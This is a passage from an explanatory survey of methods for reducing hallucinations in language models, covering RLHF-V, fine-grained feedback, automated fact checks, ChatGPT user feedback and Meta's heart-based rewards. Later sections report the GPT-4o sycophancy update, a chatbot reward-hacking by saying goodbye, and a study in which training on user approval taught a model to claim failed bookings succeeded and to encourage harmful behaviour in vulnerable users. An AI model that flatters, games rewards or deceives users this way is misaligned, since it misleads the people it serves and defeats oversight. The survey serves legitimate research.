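Many newer systems store facts outside a model, but a model often decides what to change. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), a survey, describes a shift from manually triggered corrections to automatic ones. In *Memory-R2* (2026), for example, a model compares facts from a conversation with the existing memory and decides whether to insert, update or delete an entry. The model is instructed to check that an old entry concerns the same person or thing before changing it. Automatic updates save users from maintaining the memory themselves, but the model could store a correction inaccurately or ignore it.

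Keeping old versions of a fact can also cause errors. *TASK Memory* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with a memory that contained both the original and revised versions of certain facts. When asked about those facts, the model gave the old version in 53% of its answers. If a memory contained "opened in 1887", adding the correction "opened in 1878" might not be enough. The system might also need to remove the wrong date or mark it clearly. Zep, a memory system covered in the survey, keeps conflicting facts but records when they became invalid. This is useful for facts that change, such as someone's job, but a date that was always wrong needs a different label.

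Developers also use graphs to correct answers after a model has written them. *Knowledge-Aware Self-Correction in Language Models via Structured Memory Graphs* (2025) demonstrates this with DistilGPT-2, a very small model, and makes each correction traceable to one link in the graph. *Position* (2026) describes larger systems that extract claims from a draft, compare them with a trusted graph and prompt the model to revise any that conflict. These methods depend on the graph being right. If it contained the accomplice link, such a system could replace a cautious answer with an unsupported accusation.

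Storing evidence with each fact, as PatchRAG does with its corrections, can reduce this risk. *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* (2026) explores a memory that a model can reorganise while its entries keep their links to the original evidence. With such links, an investigator who doubted the claim about the accomplice could open the press release and see that it didn't mention a violation, but the claim would stay in the memory until someone checked.

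## RLHF-V, trained on corrections of false passages

When a user of TeachMe corrects a fact, the system knows which sentence was wrong. Preference training gives a model no such information. Suppose a model writes two descriptions of a photograph of Port Ellery harbour:

- A: "A white lighthouse stands on the headland. Two fishing boats float below it. A man in a yellow coat is mending a net."
- B: "A lighthouse overlooks the harbour. One boat floats below it. A dog sleeps on the quay."

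The photograph shows the man and one boat but no dog, so each description contains one false sentence. A rater might choose A because it mentions the man. Training then favours everything in A, including the second boat, over everything in B, including the correct number of boats. Similarly, if a rater rejects a ten-sentence description because one sentence is false, training also penalises the nine true sentences.

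These accidents partly cancel out over many comparisons, but that takes a lot of data. In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) instead asked people to rewrite only the false passages. They worked with models that take both images and text as input.

### Corrections as training pairs

Annotators corrected Muffin's answers to about 1,400 prompts. Muffin is built on a 13-billion-parameter language model. In description A, they would change "Two fishing boats float" to "One fishing boat floats" and leave the rest unchanged. The corrected text becomes the preferred answer in a training pair, and the original becomes the rejected one. The answers averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrected passages. About 41% of the corrections concerned objects, 20% positions and 17% numbers.

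Yu and colleagues divide the difference between any two answers into the behaviour people want, superficial habits that happen to accompany it, and random variation in wording. Two separately written descriptions differ in all three ways, but a correction changes little except the facts and also supplies the right answer.

The corrected text also stays close to what the model would write by itself. When the researchers fine-tuned their model on 1,200 long descriptions by GPT-4V, a stronger model, it mentioned 1.8 times as many objects. But 75.3% of its answers contained a hallucination, compared with 55.5% for RLHF-V. They attribute this to the model learning to give as much detail as GPT-4V without being able to see as much.

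### Giving the corrected words more weight

Ordinary DPO counts every word equally, so three corrected words in a 60-word description make up only 5% of its score. RLHF-V uses a variant called dense direct preference optimization (DDPO), which scores a text as follows:

score = (U + γ × C) / N, where N = u + γ × c

U is the sum of the log probabilities that the model gives to the u unchanged words, and C is the same sum for the c changed words. The changed words are the false ones in the original text and their replacements in the corrected text. (Strictly, the method counts tokens, which can be parts of words.) The constant γ, which RLHF-V sets to 5, is how many times more a changed word counts than an unchanged one. Dividing by N turns the total into a weighted average, so a text can't score higher merely by being longer.

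If three of 60 words are changed, N is 57 + 15 = 72, and the changed words get 15/72 of the weight, or about 21%. Training then proceeds as in ordinary DPO, except that this score replaces the log probability of the whole answer.

Unchanged words appear in both texts, so their effects largely cancel even in ordinary DPO. Training on a corrected pair therefore already focuses mostly on the false passage, which may be why the extra weight made only a small difference in the tests.

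### Fewer hallucinations, and some loss of detail

The researchers also fine-tuned Muffin on VQAv2, a dataset of questions about images with short answers from people, and stopped cropping training images, because a crop can remove an object that the accompanying text mentions. The table compares the resulting model with Muffin and GPT-4V. All figures are percentages except those in the last row, which are the scores GPT-4 gave the models' detailed descriptions.

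| Measure | Muffin | RLHF-V | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object HalBench, answers naming an absent object | 50.5 | 12.2 | 13.6 |
| Object HalBench, named objects that are absent | 24.5 | 7.5 | 7.3 |
| MHumanEval, answers with an object hallucination | 33.6 | 21.9 | 22.6 |
| MHumanEval, answers with any hallucination | 74.7 | 55.5 | 45.9 |
| LLaVA Bench, detailed description | 79.7 | 75.3 | 102.5 |

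Object HalBench provides the most independent evidence because it compares the objects named in a description with labels that people had already attached to the image, so sounding convincing doesn't improve a description's score. However, it covers only common objects. For MHumanEval, annotators looked for every type of hallucination in 146 answers, and the improvement was smaller. The 34.8% reduction in hallucination rate that the paper's abstract reports for RLHF-V is for objects only. Across all types, the rate fell from 74.7% to 55.5%, a reduction of about 26%.

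The corrections also account for only part of that fall. Converting the percentages into numbers of answers shows what each step added:

| Version | MHumanEval answers with a hallucination, out of 146 |
|---|---|
| Muffin | 109 |
| Fine-tuned on VQAv2 only | 95 |
| Trained on corrections with ordinary DPO | 84 |
| Trained on corrections with DDPO | 81 |

Half of the improvement came from fine-tuning on VQAv2. Training on the corrections removed another 11 answers with hallucinations, and weighting the changed words removed three more, which could easily be chance. The model trained with DDPO made fewer mistakes about position than the one trained with ordinary DPO, but more about number. Restoring image cropping raised the total number of answers with hallucinations from 81 to 87, so this routine image-processing step mattered at least as much as the weighting.

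To compare corrections with whole-answer preferences, Yu and colleagues replaced their corrections with 2,200 human preferences about hallucination from another project, LLaVA-RLHF. A model trained on only 200 corrections hallucinated about as often as one trained on the 2,200 preferences. But only the corrections were tailored to Muffin's own mistakes, so having the same annotators rank Muffin's answers would have been a fairer test. When the researchers used the corrections to train a different model, LLaVA, its hallucination rate fell by only 5.9%.

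RLHF-V may have reduced hallucinations partly by giving less detail. Its score for detailed description fell from 79.7 to 75.3 and its score for complex reasoning from 97.7 to 91.6, although its conversation score rose from 89.3 to 93.1. GPT-4V named 2.1 times as many objects per answer as RLHF-V, so each of its answers had more chances to include a mistake. This helps explain why a smaller share of RLHF-V's answers mentioned an object that wasn't in the image, even though the two models were equally accurate about each object they named.

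Saying less is probably only part of why RLHF-V hallucinates less. The model also seems to rely less on what a scene usually contains. Models often name objects that are typical of a scene, such as a person in a street, whether or not they are there. Yu and colleagues compared hallucination rates for common objects in four types of scene with the rates for the same objects across all images. In the scenes where the objects were typical, the rate was higher by an average of 9.2 points for LLaVA 1.5 and 5.0 for GPT-4V, but only 1.7 for RLHF-V.

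### Separate rewards for separate errors

A few months earlier, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, had approached the same problem in text. Their model, T5-large, answered questions using passages supplied with each question. Annotators marked three types of error: irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text; claims that the passages contradicted or didn't support, which are grounding errors; and missing information.

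Two people marking the same answer often disagreed about exactly where an error began and ended, but agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence contained one. The researchers therefore trained one reward model to judge the facts in each sentence and another to judge the relevance of each part of a sentence, split at commas and semicolons. Both give +1 for no error and −1 for an error. A third model scores the completeness of the whole answer. In the main experiment, the weights were 0.5 for facts and 0.3 each for relevance and completeness.

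Suppose someone asks when the Port Ellery lighthouse opened, and the passages include the harbour log:

| Part of the answer | Relevance | Facts | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The lighthouse opened in 1887," | +1 | Sentence not finished | +0.3 |
| "after the steamer Corinna sank." | +1 | −1 | 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 |
| "The harbour has a good café." | −1 | −1 | −0.3 − 0.5 = −0.8 |

The model receives the completeness reward at the end, and the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model applies to each word. Reinforcement learning now uses a separate signal for each sentence, but that signal doesn't show that the mistake in the first sentence is the year and not the shipwreck. A correction in the style of RLHF-V would identify the year.

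Wu and colleagues made a better-controlled comparison with preferences than RLHF-V did. The same group of workers supplied both kinds of feedback on answers from the same model, and each kind took about six minutes per question. A reward model trained on preferences predicted the preferred answer only 57.2% of the time, barely above chance. The fact model was correct on 77.8% of sentences. The tasks differ, but the low accuracy on preferences suggests that a reward model could learn little from the workers' overall choices.

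On 200 test questions, workers found fewer factual errors after fine-grained training than after preference training. They judged the answers from fine-grained training more complete on 19.5% of questions and less complete on 9.5%. Preference training also reduced factual errors, but it made answers less relevant. The workers weren't independent, because they had helped to produce the training data, but they had the passages to check each claim against.

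The advantage almost disappeared when workers chose the better answer overall. They preferred the fine-grained system on 61 questions and the preference-trained one on 49, with the rest tied. A gap that small could be due to chance. Raters who judge answers as a whole can therefore miss much of an improvement in grounding.

Separate rewards also show how the goals conflict. Without the fact model, the system answered directly and ignored the passages. When asked what it cost to raise the cruise ship *Costa Concordia*, it answered $2 billion, which the passage gave as the cost of the whole disaster, including compensation. Without the relevance model, it copied so much from the passages that its answers became about 75% longer. Copying is a safe way to avoid unsupported claims, so a developer who rewards only grounding may get accurate answers full of irrelevant material.

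### Errors that annotators miss

Both methods depend on people finding the errors. Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) tested how well people do this in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* by rechecking DeFacto, a dataset in which annotators had explained the factual errors in summaries. The researchers had a language model flag anything in the summaries that might be an error, then reviewed what it flagged. They found errors in 128 of 500 summaries that the original annotators had called consistent with their sources. The final figures imply that they dropped another 88 because they couldn't decide. In the whole set, which also included summaries already known to be faulty, the number of identified errors rose from 1,627 to 2,131.

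Some of these were probably true statements that the source didn't support. If an article says a spacecraft landed on "an asteroid" and the summary correctly names the asteroid as Ryugu, a person who knows the name can easily overlook the addition. Deciding what counts as an error also involves judgement, but when two researchers reviewed the same 150 examples, they agreed on 88% of the decisions.

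Errors that annotators miss do more harm in Fine-Grained RLHF than in RLHF-V. In RLHF-V, an uncorrected false passage appears in both the original and the corrected text, so its effects mostly cancel and the model learns little about it. In Fine-Grained RLHF, a missed false sentence is labeled "no error", and the reward model learns to give similar sentences +1. If annotators regularly miss one kind of mistake, training can encourage it.

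Language models miss many errors too. Peisakhovsky and colleagues prompted four large models from 2024 to list every error in a summary. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, found 67% of the known errors, and 66% of the errors it reported were real. The models most often missed additions that were true, such as "Ryugu". When annotators replaced such additions with similar but false ones, a model detected 88.1% of them, which suggests that it had been checking whether a statement was true instead of whether the source supported it. The models also reported omissions as errors, despite instructions not to.

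### Replacing human marks with automated checks

Errors in automated marks are easier to accept when the marks can readily be collected for every new version of a model. *RLAIF-V* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), written by a team that includes several of the researchers behind RLHF-V, replaces the annotators with an openly available model. The system generates several answers to the same prompt, and a language model splits each answer into claims. Each claim is turned into a yes-or-no question, so "Two fishing boats float below it" becomes "Do two fishing boats float below the lighthouse?" The checking model estimates the probabilities of "yes" and "no", and an answer loses a point for each claim where "no" is more likely. The system then pairs answers with different scores and trains on them with DPO.

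Breaking answers into claims raised human agreement with the checking model's preferences to 96.7%, from 66.7% when the model gave each answer a single overall score. People counted as agreeing if they thought the preferred answer was at least as good as the other. But the training step uses only the order of the two answers, so it discards the location of the false claims the system found. The system makes up for this with more data, and with pairs that are similar in style and length because the same model wrote both answers under the same settings.

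LLaVA 1.5 named an absent object in 28.5% of its Object HalBench answers after training on the human corrections in the RLHF-V dataset, and in 10.1% after training on automated preferences for the same prompts. The human corrections applied to other models' answers, and Yu and colleagues found that those models' hallucinations had little in common with LLaVA 1.5's. The automated system could judge LLaVA 1.5's own answers, so its better result doesn't mean that the checking model was more accurate than people. Using human-written text as the preferred answers gave 25.7%, perhaps because the model learned superficial features of human writing. Human labels still had some value, since adding the RLHF-V data to the automated preferences improved the results further.

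The full method collected feedback on 4,000 prompts and trained the model on it, then repeated this three more times with new answers so that the feedback reflected the model's current mistakes. Collecting the feedback took about two days on eight GPUs. In MHumanEval, where people labelled the answers, the share containing a hallucination fell from 67.1% to 44.5% for LLaVA 1.5 and from 52.7% to 35.6% for OmniLMM, which checked its own claims. The OmniLMM result is more surprising, because a model that invents a boat might be expected to confirm that the boat is there. Answering one narrow question about an image seems to be easier than describing the whole image correctly.

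*On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) automates the marking of individual passages in text. Its method is called reinforcement learning for hallucination (RLFH). A model answers a question, splits its answer into statements and checks each one against passages from Wikipedia. It labels each statement as correct, wrong or unclear, notes whether the wording was hedged, and rates how informative the statement is from 1 to 5. Software then matches each statement to the words it came from and attaches the reward there. True statements earn a positive reward and false or unverifiable ones a negative reward, with more informative statements weighted more heavily. A further reward for informative sentences discourages the model from avoiding mistakes by saying almost nothing.

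Wen and colleagues also tested how much the location of the feedback matters. They gave the same judgements to the model statement by statement, sentence by sentence, or as one total for the whole answer. The table shows the average accuracy of the statements in the models' answers, across three datasets:

| Feedback attached to | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No RLFH training | 63.9% | 63.8% |
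| Whole answer | 64.7% | 65.1% |
| Each sentence | 66.9% | 65.5% |
| Each statement | 68.6% | 66.8% |

This is stronger evidence for precise feedback than the comparison in RLHF-V, because the source of the judgements and the training method stayed the same. Llama lost most of the benefit when it received only one total.

The accuracy measure has no penalty for short answers, so a model can score higher by saying less. In Qwen's biographies, the average number of false statements fell from 23.1 to 15.5, but the number of correct ones also fell, from 20.9 to 17.5, and the share of requests it answered dropped from 73% to 59%. Another method in the comparison, which fine-tuned Llama on answers selected for factuality, raised accuracy on biographies from 48.7% to 54.1% but reduced the number of correct statements per biography from 17.6 to 5.7.

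A larger Qwen model checked the statements in the final evaluation, also with an automated procedure based on external sources. It was separate from the models in training, but LLM judges have their own failings, and two models can misread a passage in the same way. Wen and colleagues warn that without human oversight, a model could state something false and then approve it. RLAIF-V has some protection against this because people checked both a sample of its preferences and the final model's answers. That protection is incomplete if they missed as many errors as DeFacto's annotators did. People reviewing errors proposed by a language model would probably find more than either could alone.

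## ChatGPT, where users flag errors and approval became a reward

The annotators behind RLHF-V rewrote each false passage they found, whereas users of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, mostly give feedback by pressing a button. But ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users in the spring of 2025, so even a tiny share of them could report more errors than any team of annotators.

OpenAI has used reports from ChatGPT users to find factual errors. It has also used user approval as a reward in training, which is riskier because people can like a false answer.

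### What the buttons let users report

*Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) describes ChatGPT's feedback buttons as they worked in May 2023. Pressing thumbs up or thumbs down opened a window for a written comment, with checkboxes based on the idea that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. A user who asked for a second answer could mark it as better, worse or the same. By May 2024, a thumbs-down led to a list of categories instead of an empty text box, and ChatGPT sometimes showed two answers so the user could pick the better one. Users can also type a correction as their next message.

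A category shows OpenAI what kind of mistake to look for, but not where it is in the answer. Users also can't change a report after sending it, even if they later learn the answer was true.

In May 2023, Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 ChatGPT users and found that 76.0% had clicked thumbs up or thumbs down, 62.9% had compared a second answer with the first, and 29.0% had written a comment. These shares are probably much lower among all users, because the researchers recruited partly through forums for active users and screened other candidates with a question about giving feedback. Meta's chatbot lets users attach a heart to a message, but only about 0.1% of messages receive one.

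More than three-quarters of the respondents were aged 18 to 34, 63.1% were men, and 41.0% had seriously used AI or data science tools before ChatGPT. People with that experience were more likely to write comments. Only 11.2% of those who wrote comments had received any reply or update from OpenAI, so most could not learn from the company whether they were right.

The reports therefore come from a particular group of people and cover only the mistakes they noticed. A programmer may well flag code that doesn't run, but almost nobody will flag a wrong date for an obscure lighthouse, because the people who ask about it don't know the answer.

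Since May 2026, ChatGPT has also let users make more precise corrections. When it uses saved memories or past chats to personalise an answer, it lists some of them, and the user can delete or correct any that are outdated. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), which announced the feature, warns that the list may omit factors that shaped the answer, so it is at best a partial explanation. The corrections concern facts about the user, not about the world.

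### Hallucination in InstructGPT and GPT-4

Before ChatGPT, OpenAI relied on hired raters to find hallucinations. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the raters checked answers to customers' closed-domain requests, such as summaries, where the model should add nothing to the text it was given. They found grounding errors, where the model made something up, in 41% of GPT-3's answers and 21% of InstructGPT's.

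OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the announcement of the models, separates the two stages of training. OpenAI gives these results:

| Measure | GPT-3 | Fine-tuned on example answers only | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate on customers' prompts | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| TruthfulQA score (higher is better) | 0.224 | 0.206 | 0.413 |

The announcement has a lower rate for InstructGPT than the paper's 21%, perhaps because the paper combined models of different sizes.

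The whole fall in hallucinations came from training the model to imitate example answers. Reinforcement learning on raters' preferences then raised the rate from 7.8% to 17.2%, so the model kept less closely to the text it was given. The same training doubled its score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids common misconceptions. One possible reason for the rise in hallucinations is that Ouyang and colleagues told raters to prioritize helpfulness when they compared answers for training, and to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluation. A fuller summary can seem more helpful even if it contains an unsupported detail.

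Ouyang and colleagues also told raters to reward humility, and they suspect this made InstructGPT hedge too much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome. ChatGPT's users receive no such instructions, so each decides what a thumbs-up means.

Lin, Gao and colleagues, at the University of Waterloo, Carnegie Mellon University and Meta, later found that the usual post-training often makes models state more false facts. They blame this partly on training on facts that are new to the model, the problem Kaplan and colleagues measured.

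OpenAI began using user reports of errors with GPT-4. For the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it collected real answers that people had flagged as not factual, reviewed them, and wrote a set of true facts for each where it could. It then judged new answers against these facts. According to Cooper and Zafiroglu, OpenAI also trained reward models on answers that ChatGPT users had flagged as non-factual, along with other labelled comparisons.

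GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 model at avoiding open-domain hallucinations, which are false claims about the world, and 29 points higher at avoiding closed-domain ones. But GPT-4 was also a more capable model, and OpenAI published no comparison with a GPT-4 trained without the flagged answers. The scores came from OpenAI's internal tests, which used GPT-4 as one of the judges of closed-domain answers. If the flagged answers used for training resembled those in the test, the gain may be smaller on mistakes that users don't report.

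### Flagged conversations as a test

In May 2026, OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default model, GPT-5.3 Instant, with GPT-5.5 Instant. It reported that the new model made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on "especially challenging" conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, and 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims on high-stakes prompts about subjects such as medicine, law and finance. Both figures come from internal evaluations, and OpenAI doesn't give the number of conversations, the grading method or either model's error rate.

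OpenAI used the flagged conversations to compare two finished models, so the 37.3% figure doesn't show that user feedback made the new model more accurate. The improvement could come from any difference between the models, including better decisions about when to search the web, which OpenAI lists among the changes. OpenAI may also have trained the new model on user reports, but measuring their effect would require training two versions of the same model, one with the reports and one without, and testing both on new questions.

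As with RLHF-V, some of the improvement may come from making fewer claims. OpenAI describes the new model's answers as "tighter and more to-the-point". Suppose the old model made 200 claims in ten answers, 40 of them wrong, and the new one made 125, with 25 wrong. Wrong claims would fall by 37.5%, but the share of claims that were wrong would stay at 20%.

### Why the same model can do better the second time

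Another problem with using flagged conversations as a test is that they include some questions the model usually gets right. A language model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, and users flag a question because one attempt went wrong.

Suppose users ask 1,150 questions once each and flag every wrong answer. OpenAI then gives the flagged questions to exactly the same model again:

| Type of question | Number asked | Chance of a wrong answer | Wrong and flagged | Wrong on the second try |
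|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly always right | 1,000 | 2% | 20 | 0.4 |
| Right half the time | 100 | 50% | 50 | 25 |
| Always wrong | 50 | 100% | 50 | 50 |
| Total | 1,150 | | 120 | about 75 |

The number of errors falls from 120 to about 75, a 37% reduction, although the model has not changed. With these invented numbers, chance alone produces a gain as large as the one OpenAI reports. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

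The remedy is to rerun the old model on the flagged questions as well. Suppose the old model gets 75 of the 120 flagged questions wrong on its second try, and the new model gets 60 wrong. The real reduction in errors is then 20%, not the 50% found by counting all 120 as the old model's errors.

OpenAI doesn't disclose whether it ran GPT-5.3 Instant again or counted the errors in the answers users had flagged. It may well have run the model again, since generating new answers from both models is normal practice. It also doesn't disclose which model gave the flagged answers.

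A second run corrects only for bad luck, so the 50 questions that the old model always gets wrong would still be in the test. A different model with the same overall accuracy would probably answer some of them correctly and fail on other questions that the old model had answered well. Nobody would have flagged those questions, so the test would leave them out, and the new model would look better without being more accurate. A fairer test would add conversations that users flagged while using the new model, or a random sample of all conversations.

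The 52.5% reduction on high-stakes prompts is some evidence that the improvement is real, since OpenAI doesn't describe those prompts as earlier failures. But greater accuracy has its own risk. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* notes that people may trust answers more while the model can still be wrong. OpenAI gave the same warning about GPT-4 in 2023.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

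In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic, or too ready to flatter and agree with users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes answers that also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Sycophancy makes answers less factual when a user believes something false, because a model that agrees will present the falsehood as true.

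OpenAI trains each update with reinforcement learning on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and user approval. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI judged that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy under control.

Even a small weight can matter if the other signals are nearly indifferent. Suppose a user writes, "I'm certain the Port Ellery lighthouse opened in 1887." One reply compliments the user's memory and agrees, and another politely gives the correct year, 1878. The older reward scores agreement at 0.5 and the correction at 0.6, while the thumbs reward scores them at 0.9 and 0.3. On the older reward alone, the correction wins. If the thumbs reward makes up a fifth of the total, agreement scores 0.58 and the correction 0.54, so training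 favours the false reply. (These scores are invented, and OpenAI's accounts don't give the real weights.)

It is less clear how new the thumbs signal was. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI describes such feedback as part of how it normally teaches its models to behave, and blames the update's problems on too much attention to short-term feedback. In its second account, OpenAI says the update added the thumbs reward. Ryan Lowe, who had co-led the InstructGPT work, took it to be OpenAI's first use of such a reward. In comments quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, he called including thumbs-up data at all "risky".

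The thumbs signal may not have been the main cause. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI wrote only that each change "may have played a part". It didn't publish a comparison of versions with and without the thumbs reward, or measurements of how often the updated model agreed with false statements.

The update did well on OpenAI's fixed sets of test questions, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users. People seemed to like the update. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was "slightly off", but OpenAI released it because of the favourable user data.

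The A/B test was a poor safeguard because it relied partly on the same signal as the training. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers, and patterns of use. The testers' unease provided less evidence, but it was more independent of the training signal.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday it had concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

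The company then promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to treat hallucination, deception and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when A/B results looked good. Until then, it had used its hallucination tests more to track progress than to stop releases. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early and to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. The promise to block releases over hallucinations is the most relevant here because it doesn't depend on users' approval. Long-term satisfaction is still a form of approval, and a user who never discovers that the lighthouse date is wrong may stay satisfied.

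A demonstration in OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5 Instant suggests that agreeing too quickly remained a problem a year later. A user uploads algebra containing a mistake and asks whether it looks right. Both the old and new models first answer yes, then find that the solution doesn't fit the original equation. The new model then finds the user's mistake and solves the problem, while the old one wrongly concludes that there is no solution. OpenAI chose this single example to show off the new model's reasoning, so it doesn't measure how often either model agrees with a mistake.

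### Training on heart reactions at Meta

OpenAI published no figures for its thumbs reward, but Meta published figures from a similar experiment on its own chatbot. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user would react to an answer with a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot a week or two later.

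The training data contained a million conversations, of which 100,000 had a heart. Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three used the same rewards for helpfulness, with a weight of 0.7, and safety, with a weight of 0.3. They differed only in the weight of the heart reward:

| Weight of heart reward | Hearts from real users | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
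|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

Each version received at least a million prompts from real users. The 28% increase is clearly larger than chance would explain, but it means about 128 hearts per 100,000 answers instead of 100. The 9.7% increase is less certain, with a margin of error from about 1% to 19%.

The helpfulness score comes from a reward model trained on expert annotators' preferences. By the preference formula given earlier, a fall of 0.25 means annotators would choose the baseline's answer over the most heart-driven version's about 56% of the time. The loss is modest, but it came with a friendlier tone rather than better information.

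The increase in "bye" is an example of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what its developers wanted. Users often give a heart to the last message of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The model learned to say goodbye more often, and in one conversation it kept doing so while the user typed gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also ended their answers with a question about half as often as the baseline.

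Han and colleagues found that their reward model was poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual answers, even though users had given some of the hearts in its training data to answers they believed were correct. Hearts clustered in emotional conversations, and the largest gains came in role-playing, relationship support and companionship. They concluded that the reward was probably useful only for tone and style, and recommended using it alongside separate factuality checks. They don't report whether the trained models made more false claims.

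Their reward model predicted user approval very well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. Because the score predicted approval so reliably, a developer could easily mistake it for a measure of quality.

### When the model can deceive the person giving feedback

Meta's users mostly rewarded warm responses. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a false statement earns a thumbs-up. They used language models to play the users because the experiment could harm real people.

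They started with Llama 3 8B, a small model that already had safety training, and trained it repeatedly on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down presses. They used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which resembles DPO but doesn't need pairs of answers. It makes answers with a thumbs-up more likely and those with a thumbs-down less likely, which suits the feedback real products collect.

In one of the four settings, a user asks the model to book something, such as a flight, and the booking software returns an error that the user can't see. Users tended to react badly when the model admitted the error, so the model learned not to mention it. Sometimes it claimed that the booking had succeeded, and sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the trip or carried on as if nothing had happened. A false claim that a flight is booked is a hallucination by the definition used here, and the model learned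 to make it from training on user approval.

Nobody can detect a failed booking from the conversation alone, so gullibility had little to do with this result. In another, therapy-like setting, the researchers varied how easily users could be influenced. Most users rewarded sensible advice, but a minority rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behaviour such as drug use. Even when that minority was 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encourage their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

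An average approval score can't reveal this. Suppose 60% of ordinary users approve of the model both before and after training, while approval among the vulnerable 2% rises from 20% to 90%. Overall approval rises from 59.2% to 60.6%, so the new version would look slightly better in an A/B test.

Standard tests also missed much of the problem. Scores on published benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity often barely changed after the harmful training, and the differences disappeared when only 2% of users were vulnerable. Adding ordinary safety data, even up to 75% of the training material, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting but improved the benchmark scores, so a developer who relied on those benchmarks would have thought the safety data had worked.

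Williams and colleagues also used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations from the training data, which often helped. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the trained model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to discourage people from booking instead, which was harder for the filter to detect.

The training also affected the model's explanations. When the researchers let it write out its reasoning before answering, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, though they had never trained it on such reasoning. They caution that the reasoning may not faithfully explain the model's answers.

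The main weakness of these experiments is that the researchers wrote the instructions for the simulated users, including the ones who rewarded bad advice. The results show what training can do with such feedback, but not how common such feedback is among real people. Unlike Meta, the researchers also used no separate reward for helpfulness or safety. They did get similar results with other models, including one with 27 billion parameters. Later experiments with human raters showed that real people can approve of convincing false answers.

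In the booking setting, the software had recorded an error, so a developer could correct the reward by checking the model's statement against that record and ignoring any thumbs-up for a booking that never happened. Most factual questions have no such record, so someone would still have to check the answer, for example by looking up the lighthouse in the harbour log.

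## Corrections that users write in ordinary conversation

A thumbs-down shows only that a user disliked an answer, but users often explain the problem in their next message. Someone who reads that the Port Ellery lighthouse opened in 1887 might reply, "No, that is the wrong year", or even say it was 1878. Users write these corrections to get a better answer, so developers don't have to ask for them. But the corrections are mixed in with ordinary messages, and some are mistaken.

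### Finding feedback in chat logs

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, sorted these remarks into five types. One of them read the first 300 conversations of more than one turn in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chatbot conversations. After leaving out offensive and non-English conversations, they had 223, of which 77 contained feedback:

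| Type of remark | Invented example | Number found |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | "I meant the lighthouse, not the harbour" | 37 |
| Correction | "No, it opened in 1878" | 18 |
| Complaint without correction | "No, that is the wrong year" | 13 |
| Request for clarification | "Are you sure about 1887?" | 24 |
| Praise | "Great, thanks" | 9 |

Fewer than a fifth of the remarks explained what the answer should have been, and some of those were about what the user wanted rather than a fact.

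To search the whole collection, the researchers gave each conversation to a language model, Mixtral 8x7B, with descriptions of the five types of feedback. They asked it to copy out any feedback and name its type, and a script discarded passages that didn't appear in the user's messages. When the researchers left out the descriptions and asked only for text that showed how satisfied the user was, the model returned 693 passages from the hand-labelled conversations, none of which matched the feedback a person had found.

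Even with the descriptions, Mixtral made many mistakes. Of the 134 passages it marked as feedback, 58 really were feedback, a precision of 43%. It found about 58% of all the feedback (its recall). Some of the errors were debatable. For example, one user asked how the chatbot worked and then whether they could make one on their own computer, which could be a request for clarification or a new question.

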